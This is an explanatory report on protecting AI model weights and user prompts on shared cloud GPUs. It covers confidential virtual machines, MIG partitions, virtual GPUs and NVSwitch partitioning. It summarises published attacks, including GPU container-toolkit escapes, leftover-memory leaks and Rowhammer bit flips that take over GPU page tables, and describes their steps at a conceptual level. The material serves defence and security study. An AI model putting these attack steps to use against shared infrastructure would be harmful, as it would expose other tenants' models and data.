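# Confidential computing and isolation for AI models on shared GPUs and virtual machines

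## What has to be protected when a model runs on shared hardware, and from whom?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep a program's data unreadable to the owner of the machine it runs on. Isolation is the older and broader practice of preventing customers who share a machine from accessing each other's data. Both matter for AI because large models need expensive GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic), and many companies rent these from a cloud provider. The renter then has secrets on someone else's computer: the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and whatever users type into it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training and fine-tuning alone at tens of millions of dollars. Its example of other data that could leak is health records that a cloud-hosted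 model processes for insurance.

The secrets need protection from two parties, the neighbour and the operator. The neighbour is an ordinary tenant, another customer whose work runs on the same hardware. The operator is whoever controls the physical machine and its host software, usually the cloud provider. A defence that works well against the neighbour may do nothing against the operator.

### The parts of a shared server

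Cloud customers seldom get direct access to the hardware. Host software called the hypervisor divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like complete computers with their own operating systems. A container is lighter because it packages only one application with its files and shares the system's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container there. A bug in the kernel can therefore expose all of those containers, while an attacker inside a virtual machine needs a bug in the hypervisor or the hardware to reach other virtual machines. Firmware, the low-level software that manufacturers supply for their chips and boards, runs beneath all of this, and much of it starts before any operating system does.

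A data-centre GPU has its own memory, separate from the server's main memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists 80 gigabytes for NVIDIA's H100. The GPU connects to the processor through PCIe, the standard link for such devices, and servers for large models connect several GPUs through NVIDIA's faster NVLink. A driver, software that runs on the processor, allocates the GPU's memory and schedules its work.

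To move data quickly, the GPU uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write main memory without the processor copying each byte. A device with unrestricted DMA could reach anybody's data, so servers contain an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device may read or write. On an ordinary server, the operator's hypervisor programs the IOMMU, so it keeps one tenant's devices out of another tenant's memory but doesn't protect either tenant from the operator.

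### One request, from arrival to answer

Suppose a hospital runs a language model on a rented server, and a doctor asks it to summarise a patient's file. By then, the server has already loaded the model's weights. Software in the virtual machine read them from an encrypted disk and decrypted them in main memory. The GPU driver then had them copied across PCIe into GPU memory, where they stay while the model runs.

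The doctor's prompt arrives encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. This encryption ends at the server, or sometimes earlier, at a machine that distributes traffic among servers. The serving software then holds the prompt in main memory as plain text, splits it into tokens (numbered word fragments), and sends the numbers across PCIe. The numbers don't protect the prompt, because anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn them back into words.

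On the GPU, each layer of the model computes activations, the intermediate results that the next layer takes as input. The layers also store two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word of the answer. Anyone who has both this cache and the weights can recover the prompt. In most current designs, the first layer's entry for a token depends only on the token and its position, so an attacker can compute the entry for every token in the vocabulary and see which one matches.

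If the model is too big for one GPU, it is split across several, which exchange activations over NVLink, often at every layer. The answer returns over PCIe as token IDs. The server converts these to text in main memory and encrypts the text with TLS only when sending it out.

| Secret | Main memory | PCIe | GPU memory | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | During loading, sometimes longer | During loading | As long as the model runs | Seldom |
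| Prompt | As text and token numbers | As token numbers | As token numbers | Only as activations |
| Activations | Seldom | Seldom | During computation | When GPUs split a model |
| Key-value cache | If the server moves it out to free space | On the same occasions | For the length of the request or longer | If one GPU passes it to another |
| Output | As token numbers and text | As token numbers | As token numbers | Only as activations |

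On an ordinary server, every copy in this table is readable. Disk encryption protects data at rest and TLS protects it in transit, but neither protects it during computation, because processors and GPUs do arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. The operator can therefore read the data in memory, and can also expose it by accident. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's technology, lists a software bug, a malicious insider and a stray crash dump as ways for a customer's data to get out, often without anyone noticing. Anything a neighbour learns also comes from sharing hardware with the victim while the victim's data is unencrypted there, rather than from the disk or network.

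Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without ever decrypting it. Chrapek and colleagues report that it has overheads of up to 10,000 times and takes minutes to run a small image classifier, which rules it out for language models at present. This has led to interest in hardware that decrypts the data but prevents anyone else from reading it.

### The neighbour and the operator

The neighbour is a tenant with no special rights. They rent a virtual machine or part of a GPU, run their own code there, and look for a flaw in the barrier or for traces that the victim leaves on shared hardware. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), says that ordinary virtual machines should give adequate protection against this attacker, and recommends confidential computing as an extra layer where it is available. The extra layer is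 useful because a neighbour who breaks out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor gains the operator's powers.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists what a hostile hypervisor can do to an ordinary virtual machine: read and write all of its memory, choose which physical memory backs it, pause it, copy it, interrupt it at any moment, and control every device presented to it. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) refers to a "misbehaving host" and notes that the host need not be malicious on purpose. The host contains a large amount of software, so not having to trust it is useful in itself.

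ANSSI treats the administrator and the person with physical access to the server as separate attackers. The distinction matters because processor vendors don't promise to stop most physical attacks. Asad and colleagues conclude that the operator usually fills both roles, so the customer trusts the same company with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. That is sensible if the worry is a rogue employee or an intruder in the host software, but much less so if the worry is the company itself.

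### How a confidential virtual machine shuts out the hypervisor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of hardware whose code and data should be inaccessible to the rest of the machine and to its operator. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. The two main technologies for running CVMs on servers are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

Both start with encryption. In AMD's version, a small security processor on the chip generates a separate AES key for each confidential virtual machine (CVM) and loads it into the memory controller, which handles all traffic to main memory. The controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it as it returns. Data inside the chip is unencrypted, and the hypervisor cannot read the key. The chip also encrypts the contents of the CVM's registers, which hold the values it is currently working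 on, whenever control passes to the hypervisor.

Encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory. A virtual machine has what looks to it like its own physical memory, divided into pages of typically 4 kilobytes. A table translates each of these guest addresses into a real location, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor controls the table. A hostile hypervisor that cannot read a page can still replace it with an older copy, overwrite it with junk, make two guest addresses point to one page, or swap the page behind an address for another. The CVM would then decrypt wrong or stale data and keep running. AMD's earlier generations, SEV and SEV-ES, had no defence against these attacks. AMD (2020) said they were built for a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, and researchers showed in practice that a malicious one could remap memory.

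SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table, with one entry for every physical page. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at which guest address it belongs, and whether the owner has accepted it. The hypervisor may assign pages, but each assignment automatically clears the "accepted" mark, and only the CVM can set it again. Asad and colleagues trace a swap step by step:

1. The CVM writes a secret at guest address A, which lies on physical page X. The entry for X has the right owner, the right address and the mark.
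2. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same CVM at the same address, and changes its translation table so that A now leads to Y.
3. The CVM reads A. The hardware looks up the entry for Y. Owner and address match, but the mark is missing, so the read fails with an exception.
4. The CVM had already accepted a page at A. The exception can only mean that the hypervisor has changed the page underneath, and the correct response is to shut down.

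The last step depends on software. If the CVM's operating system simply accepted the new page, the hypervisor could then switch between X and Y at will. The table itself stops the other tricks. Each entry holds only one guest address, which rules out double mapping, and the hardware blocks writes by anyone but the owner, which rules out junk and old copies. The hardware still lets the hypervisor read the memory, since it gets only ciphertext, but even ciphertext turned out to leak information. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so a hypervisor could see which values changed and which came back. Newer AMD chips can also hide the ciphertext if the platform turns the feature on.

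Intel moves control of the translation tables for a CVM's private memory from the hypervisor to the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot enter (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023, *Intel TDX Demystified*). The hypervisor can only send requests to the module. The module keeps a record of every page so that no page belongs to two CVMs, and here too the CVM must accept a page before using it.

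Intel also handles outside access differently. The hardware keeps an ownership bit for every 64 bytes of memory. Reads from outside return zeros, while writes go through but clear the bit. When the CVM next reads that memory, the hardware flags it and the module shuts the CVM down. The host can therefore destroy a CVM by writing to its memory, but it could already switch the CVM off. An optional 28-bit checksum, computed with a secret key, also detects changes made directly to the memory chips. It does not detect when a physical attacker restores old memory contents along with their checksum. Cheng and colleagues describe TDX 1.0; Intel has since released versions 1.5 and 2.0.

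The restrictions on access to a CVM's private memory also apply to devices. On AMD's chips, the IOMMU also checks the Reverse Map Table and blocks DMA into a CVM's private pages, and Intel's design likewise puts devices outside the boundary. Data for a GPU therefore goes through a staging buffer in ordinary unprotected memory, and the CVM has to encrypt it first so the host can't read it. Newer hardware lets an approved device access private memory directly. But a CVM by itself covers only the main-memory column of the table above. The weights, key-value cache and activations are in GPU memory nearly all the time, which is why NVIDIA added a confidential mode to the GPU itself.

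A remote customer cannot see whether these protections are switched on. Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that lets the customer check, identifying the hardware and the firmware and software it has loaded. Information can also leak in ways that bypass the protections. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, from which an attacker infers a victim's secrets. A covert channel is the same kind of signal used deliberately by two cooperating programs that have no permitted way to communicate.

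### What the technology does not promise

No vendor tries to protect availability. The hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory, so it can starve or stop a confidential virtual machine (CVM) at any time. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine. A hospital that needs its model at all hours has to rely on contracts and spare servers.

A CVM also doesn't make the code inside it correct. Bugs in the serving software are as exploitable as they would be elsewhere, and attestation accurately identifies a program without revealing whether it has a back door. The code may even need to be better than usual, because most operating-system code was written on the assumption that the machine underneath can be trusted. Reshetova and Bilbao point out that the host still supplies many of the CVM's inputs, and could feed it a false time of day or predictable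 "random" numbers.

If a model has memorised personal data from its training set, a user may also be able to extract it through ordinary queries. Chrapek and colleagues mention names, addresses, Social Security numbers and whole medical histories. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the hardware protects the weights and prompts in memory but releases the output to anyone entitled to request it.

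Finally, the customer still has to trust the chip's maker. AMD's and Intel's firmware helps enforce the isolation, and it has had flaws. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, a review by Google with Intel's help, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reported one flaw that let a hypervisor take complete control of a CVM and four that leaked the TDX Module's confidential memory. Version 1.5 had added 34,862 lines of code to the module. Intel has fixed all five flaws, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. In August 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* again listed TDX firmware flaws, some of which could let a privileged host decrypt protected memory, and reported that Google had patched its servers. Customers therefore rely on the cloud provider to install patches that are meant to keep the provider out.

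ANSSI considers confidential computing a real improvement that makes attacks from the host or other tenants harder. However, it does not consider the technology secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack, and it advises customers worried about such attacks not to use shared machines run by providers they cannot trust.

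## How is GPU hardware divided between tenants?

Providers can divide GPU hardware in ways that range from having tenants take turns on the same chip to renting each tenant a whole machine. All of these arrangements protect tenants only from each other, because the operator sets them up and can undo them.

### Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service

With time-slicing, the GPU runs one program for a short interval, saves its state and switches to the next. Searles (2021) explains in *GPU Concurrency* that the system does the scheduling, and the programs never run at the same moment. Each program has its own GPU context, which NVIDIA's *Concepts* compares to a CPU process. A context has its own address space and memory allocations, and an error in one context does not affect the others. The driver writes the page tables that translate a context's addresses into locations in GPU memory,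 and the GPU checks every access against them.

A tenant therefore can't read a neighbour's weights by guessing an address. But each tenant's data stays in the same memory chips while the other runs, either tenant can fill that memory, and they take turns using the same caches and copy engines (the GPU's DMA units).

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets up to 48 programs run on the GPU simultaneously, which helps when each is too small to keep the chip busy. The programs have separate address spaces, and the administrator can limit each one to a percentage of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the GPU's computing. The programs still share memory capacity, memory bandwidth, caches and the scheduling hardware. MPS is also weaker than time-slicing at containing errors, because it has no error isolation and one program's crash can take down the others. These limits make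 it a poor choice for tenants who don't know each other. NVIDIA describes it as a tool for cooperating processes that some people also use for unrelated applications, "accepting the challenges that such a solution brings".

### What a MIG partition owns

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip itself, into as many as seven partitions. It first appeared in NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100. The hardware splits the GPU's memory into eight slices and its SMs into seven. Each memory slice comes with its own memory controllers and its own part of the L2 cache, the large cache between the SMs and the memory. A partition, which NVIDIA calls a GPU instance, combines some slices of each kind. The administrator can't combine them freely and has to choose from a fixed list of profiles. These are the main ones for an A100 with 40 gigabytes:

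| Profile | Memory and L2 cache | SMs | Copy engines | Most that fit on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.5gb | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2g.10gb | 2/8 | 2/7 | 2 | 3 |
| 3g.20gb | 4/8 | 3/7 | 3 | 2 |
| 4g.20gb | 4/8 | 4/7 | 4 | 1 |
| 7g.40gb | All | All | 7 | 1 |

The uneven split wastes some hardware. Seven of the smallest partitions leave one memory slice unused, and two 3g.20gb partitions use all the memory but leave one-seventh of the SMs idle.

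When an SM needs data that isn't in its own small cache, the request crosses the crossbar, an on-chip network, to a bank of the L2 cache. If the data isn't there either, a memory controller fetches it from DRAM, the GPU's main memory chips. With time-slicing or MPS, any tenant's request can use any part of this route. According to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, MIG reserves the whole route by giving each instance its own crossbar ports, L2 banks, memory controllers and DRAM address buses. NVIDIA promises predictable throughput and latency even while another instance is thrashing its own cache or saturating its own memory.

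That promise about performance is specific, but NVIDIA is vaguer about secrecy, offering cloud providers "enhanced isolation for customers". Some parts of the GPU, including the power supply and the PCIe link, also lie outside the reserved route. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied the GH200, a module that joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. They found that all MIG instances share one pool of the counters used to decide which memory pages move to the GPU, and that a neighbour can learn something from this.

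An administrator can further divide a GPU instance into compute instances. Each compute instance has its own SMs but shares the GPU instance's memory and copy engines, so two tenants in the same GPU instance do not have separate paths to memory.

MIG also limits what a tenant can run. MIG mode does not support direct GPU-to-GPU traffic over NVLink or PCIe (NVIDIA, 2024), and AWS warns that models split across several GPUs need whole GPUs. A partition may also have too little memory for a model. A model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes for its weights alone, more than the smallest slice of an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold.

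### Why containers on MIG still share a driver

Providers often give each MIG instance to a container. A program in the container uses the GPU by calling NVIDIA's CUDA library, which passes the request to nvidia.ko, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel. Because containers share the kernel, two tenants on separate MIG instances send their requests to the same privileged software.

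The GPU's kernel driver sets up the partitions that the hardware enforces. It creates the instances, allocates memory and writes the page tables. The Linux kernel's cgroups feature controls which container may open which MIG device. A tenant who exploits a bug in the driver or kernel can therefore bypass the partitions without defeating the GPU's hardware.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues nonetheless treat a MIG instance in a container as the strongest separation available on a shared GH200, because NVIDIA doesn't offer virtual GPUs on Arm platforms. On other servers, the provider can put each tenant in a virtual machine.

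### Virtual GPUs

A virtual GPU (vGPU) looks like an ordinary GPU to the virtual machine that uses it. Each virtual machine has its own kernel and its own copy of NVIDIA's driver, so a tenant who exploits a bug in that driver exposes only their own machine. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which runs with the hypervisor, creates the vGPUs and manages the physical chip.

On servers with NVSwitch, vGPUs use SR-IOV, a PCIe feature that makes one device appear as several. The hypervisor assigns these virtual devices to different virtual machines, and the IOMMU can restrict each virtual device to its own tenant's main memory. Each vGPU also gets a fixed amount of GPU memory, which stays reserved until the administrator destroys the vGPU.

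NVIDIA's vGPU *Overview* describes three modes. Time-sliced vGPUs take turns on all the streaming multiprocessors (SMs). MIG-backed vGPUs run at the same time, each on its own GPU instance with its own SMs, cache and bandwidth. NVIDIA claims strong hardware isolation of memory and faults for both, so MIG mainly adds separate computing hardware and steadier performance. The third mode, available only on the RTX PRO 6000 and 4500 Blackwell server cards, lets several virtual machines take turns inside one MIG instance. NVIDIA suggests it for providers who want hard boundaries between groups of tenants, which implies a softer boundary within each group.

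Every tenant on the GPU still shares the Virtual GPU Manager, which replaces the shared kernel driver as the target for attackers and has at least as much privilege.

### A whole GPU or a whole server

In passthrough, the hypervisor gives a physical GPU to one virtual machine, whose driver controls the hardware directly. No other tenant uses the GPU until this one leaves. A malicious tenant could misuse the GPU's DMA to reach other tenants' main memory, and only the IOMMU prevents this. NVIDIA lists the IOMMU as a requirement for passthrough. Tenants still share the hypervisor, and usually the processor, main memory and some PCIe hardware.

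A tenant who rents a whole server doesn't share its GPUs or CPU with other tenants. If the provider rents it as bare metal, without a hypervisor, the tenant has more direct access to the firmware, so the provider has to check the firmware before renting the server to the next customer. Tenants still share the data-centre network and storage.

Tenants may also still share NVLink. In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, NVLink connects GPUs in different servers, and the provider has to divide it into partitions. NVIDIA states that GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them, but cautions that NVLink partitioning does not isolate other networks or storage.

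### Dividing the NVSwitches

The same issue arises inside a single server when several tenants hold whole GPUs. An eight-GPU H100 server has four NVSwitch chips, and each GPU has 18 NVLink connections to them. One GPU can read and write another's memory over these connections. The IOMMU can't prevent this because the traffic goes from GPU to GPU without passing through the processor. The switches therefore need their own isolation, which a program called Fabric Manager sets up.

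NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide (2019, last revised March 2025) describes three ways to divide GPU hardware between tenants. In the full passthrough model, a tenant gets some of the switches along with the GPUs. The hypervisor blocks links that lead outside the tenant's group and filters access to the switches' control registers. This model wastes bandwidth. On an A100 server, a virtual machine with four GPUs gets three of the six switches and can use only 6 of each GPU's 12 links. For H100 servers, NVIDIA's table of configurations lists only virtual machines with one or eight GPUs.

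NVIDIA recommends the shared NVSwitch model instead. A small trusted virtual machine, the Service VM, controls all the switches and runs Fabric Manager, while tenants receive only GPUs. On an H100 server, a tenant's virtual machine starts as follows:

1. The hypervisor picks a group of free GPUs from a list of supported partitions.
2. It asks Fabric Manager to activate that partition.
3. Fabric Manager programs the switches to deny access to GPUs outside the partition.
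4. The hypervisor starts the tenant's virtual machine with those GPUs attached.

Tenants with two or four GPUs keep their full NVLink bandwidth and can't see or reprogram the switches. Since the H100, however, tenants' GPUs have sent the Service VM special packets over NVLink to obtain their configuration and to adjust the switches for some workloads. Fabric Manager therefore processes input from tenants who may be hostile, and a bug in it could affect every partition.

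The third model is for vGPUs and works similarly, except that the host runs Fabric Manager itself. For both models, NVIDIA advises providers to check the routing tables regularly with an audit tool, which doesn't work on the newer B200 and B300 servers.

### Clearing GPU memory between tenants

When a tenant leaves, the model's weights and the last users' prompts may still be in GPU memory. CUDA's ordinary memory allocation doesn't guarantee that the next program gets blank memory, so something else has to erase the old data.

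NVIDIA's procedure for whole GPUs is to shut down the virtual machine, deactivate its NVLink partition and reset the GPUs if the shutdown hasn't already done so. The procedure has no separate step for erasing memory. A reset stops all work and discards the GPU's settings, but it doesn't by itself prove that all data in DRAM has been erased, so a careful provider would overwrite the memory or test for leftover data. In rack-scale systems, the default multi-tenancy mode in NVIDIA's 580 driver also requires a reset when a GPU moves between partitions.

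A provider can't reset a GPU while other tenants are using it. If one MIG tenant leaves while another keeps working, the software that manages the partitions has to erase the departing tenant's memory. The same applies to a vGPU, whose reserved memory becomes available to other tenants once the administrator destroys the vGPU. Tenants who share a GPU therefore depend on that software to erase memory as well as to keep them separate.

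### An eight-GPU server with four tenants

Suppose an H100 server has two processors with four GPUs attached to each, and the provider uses the shared NVSwitch model. Tenant A has a virtual machine on the first processor with all four of its GPUs. Tenant B has a virtual machine on the second processor with one GPU. A third virtual machine, also on the second processor, has one GPU in MIG mode. Tenants C and D each run a container in that virtual machine, and each container has one MIG instance. The other two GPUs are idle.

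| Pair | GPU | NVLink | Software | PCIe and IOMMU | Processor and main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Nothing | The switches, but B has no other GPU to reach through them | Hypervisor, Service VM | Normally nothing | The link between processors; memory controllers only if one tenant's data is in the other processor's memory |
| A and C, A and D | Nothing | The switches, but MIG rules out direct GPU-to-GPU traffic | Hypervisor, Service VM | Normally nothing | Same as A and B |
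| B and C, B and D | Nothing | No traffic from either | Hypervisor, Service VM | IOMMU hardware, perhaps a PCIe switch | Second processor's last-level cache and memory controllers |
| C and D | Power supply, firmware; separate SMs, L2 banks and GPU memory controllers | No traffic from either | All of the above, plus the guest kernel and NVIDIA driver | The GPU's PCIe link and one set of IOMMU permissions | Cache, memory controllers and possibly the same cores |

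B has a whole GPU but still competes with C and D for main memory. If C loads a large model, the second processor's memory controllers get busy, and B's transfers may slow down. The hypervisor prevents B from reading C's data, but B can still notice the delay.

C and D have the weakest separation even though MIG divides their GPU in hardware. The IOMMU permissions in this setup apply to their whole virtual machine, so the permissions keep the GPU out of A's and B's main memory but don't separate C from D. The provider could fix this by giving C and D separate virtual machines with MIG-backed vGPUs. They would then no longer share a guest kernel or driver, though they would share the Virtual GPU Manager. If a fifth tenant rented the two idle GPUs as a pair, its NVLink traffic would pass through the same switches as A's.

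### Which arrangements work with confidential mode

This server couldn't run in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which covers the May 2026 release of its confidential container software, states that confidential mode supports neither MIG nor vGPU. All GPUs on a host must be in confidential mode, so a provider can't turn it on for only the tenants on that host who ask for it. MPS was also unsupported as of August 2025, according to that month's release notes from NVIDIA (2025), but may be supported later.

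NVIDIA's marketing has confused customers about whether MIG works with confidential computing. Its MIG product page advertises instances isolated "with confidential computing" on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that the system rejected the combination, and a reply confirmed that it wasn't supported. The technical documentation is a better guide to what customers can use.

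Two arrangements remain. The August 2025 release allows several confidential virtual machines (CVMs) on one host, each with one whole GPU. If a CVM has more than one GPU, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the 2026 software require the provider to assign it every GPU in the server. B could therefore keep its single GPU, but C and D would each need a whole one, and A would have to rent all eight GPUs to use four.

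## Can one tenant break out or corrupt another's memory?

On some systems, a tenant can break out or corrupt another's memory. Researchers have escaped from GPU containers to the host, recovered data that another program left on the GPU, and taken over whole machines by flipping bits in GPU memory. Each attack depends on particular software versions, settings or memory chips, so a serious attack on one shared server may be impossible on another.

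### Escaping from a container

Containers don't normally include a GPU driver, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives each new container access to the GPU and the host's driver libraries. The toolkit has to run as root, the account with full control of the system, while it processes a container image that a tenant may have written. Wiz, a cloud security company, found two flaws that arose from this combination, and NVIDIA rated both 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

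The first, CVE-2024-0132, was a race condition. The toolkit checked a file path in the container image before using it, and a malicious image could change where the path led between the two steps. The toolkit would then attach the host's file system to the container. The container could only read those files, but an attacker could use it to reach the socket that controls the container software and start a new container with full privileges. The only condition was that the attacker's image had to run, and shared GPU services run customers' images as a matter of course. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024 (version 1.16.2), but it was incomplete, and NVIDIA closed the remaining gap in February 2025 (version 1.17.4).

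The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, became public in July 2025 and was simpler to exploit. Just before a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host. The helper accepted environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) from the container image, and one of these could make it load the attacker's code. Wiz demonstrated the escape with a three-line image definition. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

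A container escape that gains root on the host exposes every tenant there, because containers have no protection from the host's root account. Root can read any process's memory, open any GPU device, and load code into the kernel. It can also read stored passwords and access keys, which may give access to other servers. MIG doesn't prevent this, since root can reconfigure the partitions.

If the containers run inside a virtual machine, a tenant who escapes one can harm only the other tenants in that virtual machine. In the earlier example of a server with four tenants, C could escape and read D's prompts and weights, but not A's or B's. This is the main argument for giving each tenant a separate virtual machine, even when a container would be cheaper.

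### Flaws in the driver and the vGPU software

A tenant can also attack the GPU driver without going through the toolkit. A memory error in the driver's kernel module may let an ordinary user run code with kernel privileges. NVIDIA's January 2026 driver bulletin listed one such flaw in the Linux driver, CVE-2025-33219, an integer overflow that could lead to code execution. For containers on a shared kernel, the consequences are the same as for a toolkit escape.

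The same bulletin listed CVE-2025-33220 in the Virtual GPU Manager. A malicious virtual machine could make the manager use memory it had already freed, which again might lead to code execution. This flaw is more worrying for a provider that has separated its tenants properly, because all the vGPU tenants on a GPU share the manager. NVIDIA rated both flaws as high severity and fixed them in new driver releases. NVIDIA describes only what a successful exploit of either flaw might do, whereas Wiz demonstrated working escapes.

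A provider has to install these updates on the host, and updating the host driver usually means stopping every tenant's GPU work. Tenants can't install them themselves and often can't see which version the host runs.

### Data left behind on the GPU

An attacker can sometimes read a previous user's data from a GPU without breaking into anything. The best-known case is *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits. It showed that some GPUs didn't clear local memory, a small, fast scratchpad inside each compute unit, when one program finished and another started. A program that read its local memory before writing to it would find the last program's data.

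The scratchpad is small, but a language model fills it repeatedly. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of work, or about 181 megabytes per query to a 7-billion-parameter model. This was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy. The attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim. To turn the recovered numbers back into text, the attacker also had to know which model the victim was using.

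The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find it on NVIDIA's. Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches, and Apple fixed its newer chips (the A17 and M3) but left some older devices exposed. AMD introduced an optional mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running side by side. An administrator has to turn it on, so a shared AMD GPU's protection from this attack still depends on its configuration.

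Main GPU memory needs clearing too. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) observed that the runtime on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, overwrites freed memory with zeros, so the data isn't simply left for a later program. But the zeros helped them locate a victim's data once they had gained control of the GPU's memory by other means. They filled memory with a known pattern, let the victim run, and looked for pages that had turned to zero. The victim had kept its data in those pages and would probably use them again the next time.

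### How Rowhammer flips a bit

They gained control using Rowhammer, which changes data that the attacker has no permission to access. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading any part of a row activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in adjacent rows. This is normally harmless because the memory controller refreshes every row at regular intervals, 32 milliseconds for GDDR6 memory. But if a program activates the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in an adjacent row can lose enough charge to change from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

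Page tables and access checks don't prevent this, because the attacker reads only its own memory rows and the bit flip happens in a row that may belong to another tenant.

Researchers have studied Rowhammer on ordinary main memory since 2014, but GPUs looked harder to attack. *GPUHammer* (2025) explains that GPU memory refreshes faster than a processor's and may contain undocumented defences. One such defence, target row refresh, detects rows that are activated suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker can hide the important row among many decoys.

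Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used this approach in GPUHammer to produce the first bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. They found eight flips on an A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, across four banks (sections of a memory chip, each with its own rows). In a shared, time-sliced setting, a single flip in a victim's image-recognition model cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

One flipped bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. A model's weight is often a 16-bit floating-point number, with five bits for the exponent, which sets its scale. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. Its effect then outweighs everything else in the later layers.

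With GPUHammer, an attacker could ruin a neighbour's model but couldn't read it, and eight flips on a single card didn't show whether other cards had the same weakness. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and found flips on 16 of 17 A6000s and on none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation. The vulnerable A6000s ranged from 233 flips per gigabyte to 4,051, so results from one card are a poor guide to how hard the next will be to attack. Hammering a victim row from both sides also reduced the number of activations needed on their test card from about 13,000 to 8,500.

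### From one flipped bit to all of GPU memory

Three papers from 2026, *GDDRHammer*, *GeForge* and *GPUBreach*, describe attacks that flip bits in the page tables that translate a program's addresses, rather than in model weights. Each page table entry contains a frame number, which identifies the physical block of memory behind an address. Only the driver is supposed to change these entries, but NVIDIA GPUs keep the tables in GPU memory, in the same DRAM chips as every tenant's data.

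If a bit flips in the frame number of one of the attacker's own page table entries, the entry points to a different location. In the flips that Lin, Yan and colleagues could use, the new location was between 16 megabytes and 32 gigabytes away, depending on the bit. If it holds another of the attacker's page tables, that one flip is enough to let the attacker edit the table as if it were ordinary data. The attacker can then write their own translations and read or change any location in GPU memory, including other tenants' weights and prompts.

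The hard part is getting one page table into a spot where a bit will flip, and a second into the spot where the altered entry will point. NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data. All three teams found that if a program makes the driver create enough tables, it runs out of reserved space and starts placing new ones among ordinary data. The attacker can influence where they go by freeing memory at the right moment.

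In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attack one level higher in the GPU's page table hierarchy, at the directories that point to the page tables. Flipping a bit in a directory entry sends the GPU to a fake page table that the attacker has prepared. They also found more than 1,100 flips on a GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, so the problem isn't confined to the A6000.

Most bit flips are useless to an attacker because they hit the wrong part of an entry. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of theirs. Lin, Yan and colleagues found 34 flips in six banks of an A6000, of which nine were suitable, or about one for every three hours of searching. Each card needs to be searched only once, because the same cells tend to flip again. Lin, Yan and colleagues took an average of 17 seconds to gain control of GPU memory once they knew a suitable flip.

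They first used that control to attack a cryptographic library that keeps secret keys in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, and recovered the complete key in 44 out of 1,000 attempts. They also leaked model weights from an inference server. A language model's weights are far easier to steal than these keys because they stay in place for as long as the server runs.

In another experiment, they changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the models' weights for tampering would not reveal the attack, because the weights were intact. For tenants, this is probably a worse threat than GPUHammer's random damage, since an attacker who can edit code could in principle make subtler changes than ruining every answer.

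### Does the IOMMU keep the attacker out of the host?

A GPU page-table entry also contains a field that indicates whether the address is in GPU memory or the server's main memory. An attacker who can edit entries can change this field to make the GPU read or write main memory through DMA, unless the IOMMU blocks the request.

A tenant can break out when the IOMMU is off. Starting from an ordinary user's program, Hu and colleagues gained access to all of the host's main memory in 63 seconds on average. Wan and colleagues also reached host memory and obtained root with the IOMMU off. This setting is common on workstations because BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off by default, as Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes.

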